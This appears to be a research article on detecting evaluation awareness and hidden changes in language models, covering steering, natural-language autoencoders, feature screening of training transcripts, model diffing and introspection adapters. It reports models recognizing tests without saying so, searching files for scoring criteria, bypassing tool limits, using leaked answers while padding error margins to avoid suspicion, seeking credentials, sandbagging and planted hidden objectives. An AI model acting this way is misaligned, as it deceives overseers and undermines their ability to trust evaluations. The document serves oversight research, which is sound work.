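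Researchers outside Anthropic disagreed about how to improve the method. One proposal was to steer at several layers until stated awareness fell to zero, which would give more confidence that unstated awareness had also fallen. An objection was that steering might make the model less willing to mention its suspicions without removing them, in which case stated awareness would be a poor measure of success. There is some evidence that steering can work when the model's behavior in use is already known. The same outside researchers had trained models to behave differently in tests and in use, and steering made those models show their in-use behavior on prompts that looked like tests.

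The audit didn't prevent the release of Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic changed its training for Claude Opus 4.5. It stopped using training prompts that resembled honeypots and removed other parts of the process that had encouraged the model to reason about being tested. Opus 4.5 still stated that it was in a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but steering against evaluation awareness now had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Perhaps good behavior no longer depended on recognizing a test, or perhaps the steering missed the relevant representation.

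### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, said less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested. But Anthropic also found that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz predicts that later models will get better at recognizing tests and mention it less, though he agrees with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting the results much. If that prediction is right, developers couldn't take a falling rate of stated awareness as evidence that models recognize tests less often.

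In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for unstated awareness with a new method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) turns a single activation vector into a few short passages of text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

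1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the explanations are readable, so the researchers kept them readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalizing it for straying too far from that style.

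Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) by taking 50 random tokens from each response and having a grader read the explanation of each one. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

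The absolute percentages mean little, because a response counts as aware if the grader flags any of its 50 explanations. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would still wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often included none from the sentence where the model stated it. Detected awareness also doesn't always mean that the model suspected a safety test. Some explanations on SWE-bench only named the benchmark, so the model may have recognized a familiar format.

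Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. The measured rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although some of the differences were within the noise.

### Can an explanation in words be trusted?

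NLA explanations contain false statements. One explanation wrongly stated that a prompt about a rabbit included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Readers can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's internal representations this way. Claims were more often accurate when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighboring tokens. In principle, the reconstructor offers another check, because removing a true claim should make the reconstruction worse. On average it did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

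In the Opus 4.6 audit, NLA explanations helped researchers find out why early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such response, the explanations referred to Russian many tokens before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt clearly pointed to Russia. Four other responses, in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern. Because the model seemed fixed on the user's supposed native language, the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

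A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, much like the Llama model that Hoffend examined. An auditing agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

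The setup also helped the agents, because the researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model biases. At a later layer, the NLA revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agents could search only the pre-training documents, a simple search usually found the motive, and the NLA added nothing.

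An NLA is applied to one model at a time, so these results don't come from comparing checkpoints. A developer could run the same NLA on several checkpoints, since it seems to work on closely related versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully, though. The compute required would also limit how often a developer could do this, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens to generate, which rules out explaining every token of a training run.

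### Screening the training transcripts

SAE features take much less compute, and Anthropic used them to screen training as it happened. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), researchers chose concepts such as deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress, and found SAE features for each. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set.

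Every feature in such a screen adds another chance of a false alarm, so Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception. The researchers reviewed the most worrying groups themselves.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, features for stealth and for bypassing security were active while it used a desktop application to run commands that its tools didn't allow. In both cases, the features accompanied behavior that was already visible in the transcript. The screen helped Anthropic find these transcripts among many others, but it didn't predict the behavior.

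In a third transcript, Anthropic had asked the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied the files instead. The solution was valid, yet a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model planned it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage broader misbehavior, as in emergent misalignment. The active feature would then be an early warning of a disposition that training had not yet produced, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the disposition ever appeared.

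Internal features can also help distinguish accidents from intentional acts. In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a query that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which suggests that the broad query was a mistake. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, while features for avoiding suspicion were active.

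If developers train a model to keep a signal low, that signal may lose its value as a warning. Dubach raises this concern about activations decoded into text in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Anthropic never used the features as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes corrected problems in training that the screen had revealed.

### When feature changes don't explain behavior

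Anthropic had less success when it tried to explain how training had changed the behavior of Mythos Preview. The researchers collected transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pre-trained and the post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions increased most over post-training, while concealment and destructive actions decreased slightly. The increases may be exaggerated because the transcripts were selected for misbehavior by a post-trained model.

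The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behavior often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activation didn't always mean the same thing. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature had shifted and how strongly it influenced behavior, which matches what Vetter and colleagues had found in much smaller models. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data was more useful, because it found examples where very similar behavior had been rewarded.

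The same feature could make misbehavior more or less likely, depending on its strength. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it didn't have. Strengthening an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model more likely to refuse to continue, and weakening it led the model to solve the task by ordinary means. In other cases, a moderate increase made misbehavior more likely and a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and its wrongness. A high reading could therefore mean that the model is about to do something unsafe or about to stop.

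It is also hard to check whether the internal findings predicted anything about the released model, because Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved.

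### From Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic used the same kind of feature screening for Claude Opus 4.7, and evaluation awareness has remained a problem in its later models. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that internal evidence suggested the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 stated its awareness more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, although data from one automated auditing tool suggested the opposite.

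*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection also applies to NLAs, since in the study of Haiku 3.5, versions of Claude wrote the explanations, acted as the auditing agent and graded the agent's reports.

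Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness that it doesn't always state, and that it sometimes acts recklessly while internally representing its actions as transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds that, overall, the model has no new concerning alignment properties.

Anthropic's clearest recent change in judgment came in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a change in any internal feature.

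## Would comparing the two models' answers have found the same changes?

Some of what Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed in its answers. The final model said more often than the earlier checkpoint that it was being tested, so anyone who compared enough of their answers would probably have noticed the change. That comparison doesn't require an SAE or access to activations. An internal method is worth the extra work only if it finds changes that a good comparison of answers would miss.

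### Two ways to compare answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied how much the answers alone can reveal. They collected one answer from each of the two models to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then looked for differences in two ways.

The first method uses a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to propose hypotheses. Gemini reads the two answers to each prompt and lists how they differ. A clustering program groups similar differences from different prompts, and Gemini sums up each group in a sentence, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The researchers discarded a group if the same model showed the trait in fewer than 65% of the group's differences.

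The second method uses an SAE trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama processed each prompt with its answer, and the SAE converted the activations into latents. The researchers counted how often each latent was active on each model's answers and kept those with the largest differences between the two models. Gemini then turned these latents into hypotheses.

The SAE in this method describes the text of the answers, not the internal state of the models that wrote them. Both methods therefore compare outputs, so a tie between them can't show that looking inside the models is unnecessary.

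The researchers scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model chose which of the two answers better fit a hypothesis, without being told which answer the hypothesis predicted. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis's prediction. The table gives examples, with accuracy first and frequency second.

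| Models compared | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful or unethical advice (100%, 3.4%); shorter answers (94.2%, 82.6%) | Harmful advice presented as a simple solution (96.5%, 17.2%) |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume a female user | Shorter answers (97.3%, 83.0%); invented facts (72.0%, 26.5%) | Shorter answers (96.3%, 32.7%); repetitive or broken text (88.6%, 7.0%) |
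| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables (96.5%, 11.4%) | More table symbols (95.7%, 9.2%); more mathematical notation (78.7%, 18.8%) |

Overall, the two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, and three other language models rated them about equally interesting. The language-model method described behavior more directly, while the SAE method often described punctuation or connecting words. Only the language-model method found that the misaligned Qwen model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A direct count confirmed the previously undocumented differences between the Gemini releases. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

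Researchers have traced changes like Qwen's emergent misalignment to persona latents. Here, comparing answers on prompts that nobody had chosen for the purpose was enough to find the misalignment. But this model already gave harmful advice, so we can't tell from this result whether an internal comparison would have found the change earlier in training.

### The trait that both methods missed

Neither method revealed that the Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. The differences they found were real but were side effects of the fine-tuning.

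The training had worked, since the model's answers assumed a female user on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. However, few people ask a chatbot such things. Another language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to elicit the assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A repeat with 513 prompts, chosen from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

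The grading was also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the judge counted this as an assumption about the user in only one of them.

The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the trait, but they did not test this. One candidate method comes from Minder and colleagues, who measured the average activation difference on random web text and found that it often revealed the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Until someone tries this method on this model, the example shows a limit of comparing answers but does not show that an internal method would have done better.

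The scoring has a similar gap. It evaluates only the hypotheses a method proposes, so missing a change doesn't lower the method's score.

### How many answers does a rare behavior take?

Suppose a model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000. A comparison of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including even one such answer, and a single answer would be too little to form a group. If p is the rate of misbehavior, the number of independent answers n needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

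1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000. If the grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, those 30,000 answers will also produce about 30 false alarms, compared with three real cases on average.

Even a confirmed case wouldn't show that training caused the behavior, because the original model might do the same thing just as rarely. If the two models had the same rate, each bad answer would be equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that five bad answers all came from the new model would be 1/32, or about 3%. That result would be reasonable evidence of a change. To have a 95% chance of collecting five, a developer would need about 92,000 answers from each model.

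An internal measurement depends on different quantities. Suppose that a feature's activation rises by δ on average when the same prompt is run through the new model instead of the old one, and that this rise has a standard deviation of σ across prompts. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then has a 95% chance of detecting the rise with

n = (3.29 × σ/δ)² prompts

If the average rise is half a standard deviation, 44 prompts are enough to detect it. Searching a dictionary of 131,072 latents requires a much stricter threshold, but that raises the number only to about 174. The formula doesn't include how often the model misbehaves.

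Comparing activations takes fewer prompts than comparing answers only if the feature rises on prompts where the model still behaves well. This could happen if the model leans slightly towards a bad persona, so that every answer carries a small risk of misbehavior. It won't happen if the misbehavior depends on a trigger found in one prompt out of 10,000 and the feature is active only when the trigger is present. A developer would then need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger, whether they looked at activations or at answers. Fewer prompts would be enough if related prompts produced part of the signal, as they did for Haselhorst and colleagues.

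Harmless training also raises the activation of some features, so the developer still has to confirm that the rise matters. One way is to sample answers to the prompts on which the feature is most active. If the model misbehaves in one in 100 of those answers, a sample of 300 will very likely include at least one case.

### What internal tools added in auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, and three teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

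In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or inserting flaws into reward functions. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

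The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools didn't use the model's internals:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
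| The model continues raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |

For each of these techniques, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the techniques did no better than chat, so the improvement came from broad sampling as well as from the techniques.

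Whether internal tools helped depended on the model's training. For models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession. For models given the stronger kind, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent followed up the false leads.

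An SAE clearly helped with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered the skepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone, but in eight with the SAE, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government. However, sampling answers with fixed first words succeeded in 15 of 16. For models that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, no internal tool helped, but having the model write user messages exposed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. The users in those messages often claimed to work at Anthropic.

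Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

Two design choices limit what AuditBench can show about model diffing. The SAE and the other tools that read activations used only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a feature that activates only for a particular kind of user. Also, none of the tools compared the suspect model with the original Llama, although it was available. Activation differences greatly helped the agent that Minder and colleagues tested, but their models hadn't been through AuditBench's training against confession, so it's unclear whether such differences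 would help here.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to train a model to report how it differs from its earlier version. Like natural-language autoencoders, this produces an explanation in words, but the explanation covers a whole round of fine-tuning instead of a single activation. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They started with many fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change, and trained a single small adapter that makes any of these copies describe its change when added to it. They then added the adapter to copies it had not been trained on.

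In their main test, each copy referred to a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. Without giving the code, they asked each copy what topic it had learned, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how close they came to the real topic. The average was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 without it, and 1.38 for guessing the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions. With the adapter, the score was still 4.66 when the code was an invisible character, which had never appeared in the adapter's training.

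This is good evidence that an internal method can find behavior that sampling misses, since the hidden behavior never appeared in the answers. But the adapter had learned that there was always a topic to name. It was almost useless when the researchers applied it to copies trained on news stories and asked for the headline.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, generalized the method by using larger models, many more kinds of behavior, and an added training stage that favors accurate reports over invented ones. They report that the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier internal tool. But the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one percentage point.

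The researchers also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. Without the adapter, the model's answers identified two of its 52 reward-seeking habits. With it, they identified 16 but never stated the objective behind the habits.

A harder case was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In an earlier exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods, some of which used the models' internals, had failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. With the adapter, those models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often reports behaviors from its training that the model doesn't have, so a developer can use a report only as a lead.

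### Side effects that nobody planted

All of these adapters learned from behaviors that researchers had planted. In ordinary fine-tuning, the worrying change may be a side effect of training for something else. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published, many for purposes unrelated to safety, such as medicine or translation. They ran each fine-tune and its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a grader rated each answer's compliance from 1 to 5. They used the change in average rating to determine whether each fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in each category, and by how much. On average, the fine-tunes became riskier in many categories, but in both model families they became safer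 on requests to infringe copyright.

The researchers then trained adapters to report these shifts. They also changed the adapter's design. Each layer of a fine-tuned model adds a change, Δh, to the original layer's output, h₀. The earlier adapters see only the layer's input. The new one, called the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), takes h₀ and Δh as separate inputs:

adapter output = B [A₁ · norm(h₀) ; A₂ · norm(Δh)]

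A₁, A₂ and B are learned matrices, "norm" rescales each vector, and the semicolon joins the two results into one vector. The adapter can therefore respond directly to what fine-tuning changed.

The training set covered nine categories, and the test set included four others, along with fine-tunes from publishers with no models in the training set. The accuracy and macro-F1 scores below are averaged over both model families. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

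| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Earlier type of adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

DAIA did best on new models, but a plain classifier did better on new categories in familiar models. The test in the last column is closest to real use, and the results there are modest. DAIA identified the direction of the shift in 56.3% of the Qwen cases, compared with 48.4% for always giving the same answer. For Gemma, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. This test included only 12 Qwen and nine Gemma fine-tunes, so small differences are weak evidence. Asking the model directly scored below random guessing,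 probably in part because any answer without one of the expected phrases counted as wrong.

Yoshida and colleagues agree that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage over a classifier. An adapter can also write a report on what changed, and DAIA's reports scored higher than those from the earlier type of adapter. However, GPT-5.6 Luna graded the original answers, wrote the reference reports and judged the adapters' reports, so any blind spot it has would affect all three.

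"Before" in this study means before a developer runs the safety tests on a new fine-tune. Like the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, the adapter learned to reproduce the results of a behavioral test, so developers could use it instead of running that test on every model. It is less suited to finding dispositions the test misses. If a model had become dangerous only on prompts unlike the 1,523 requests, its training label would have been "largely unchanged", and the adapter would have learned to give that answer.
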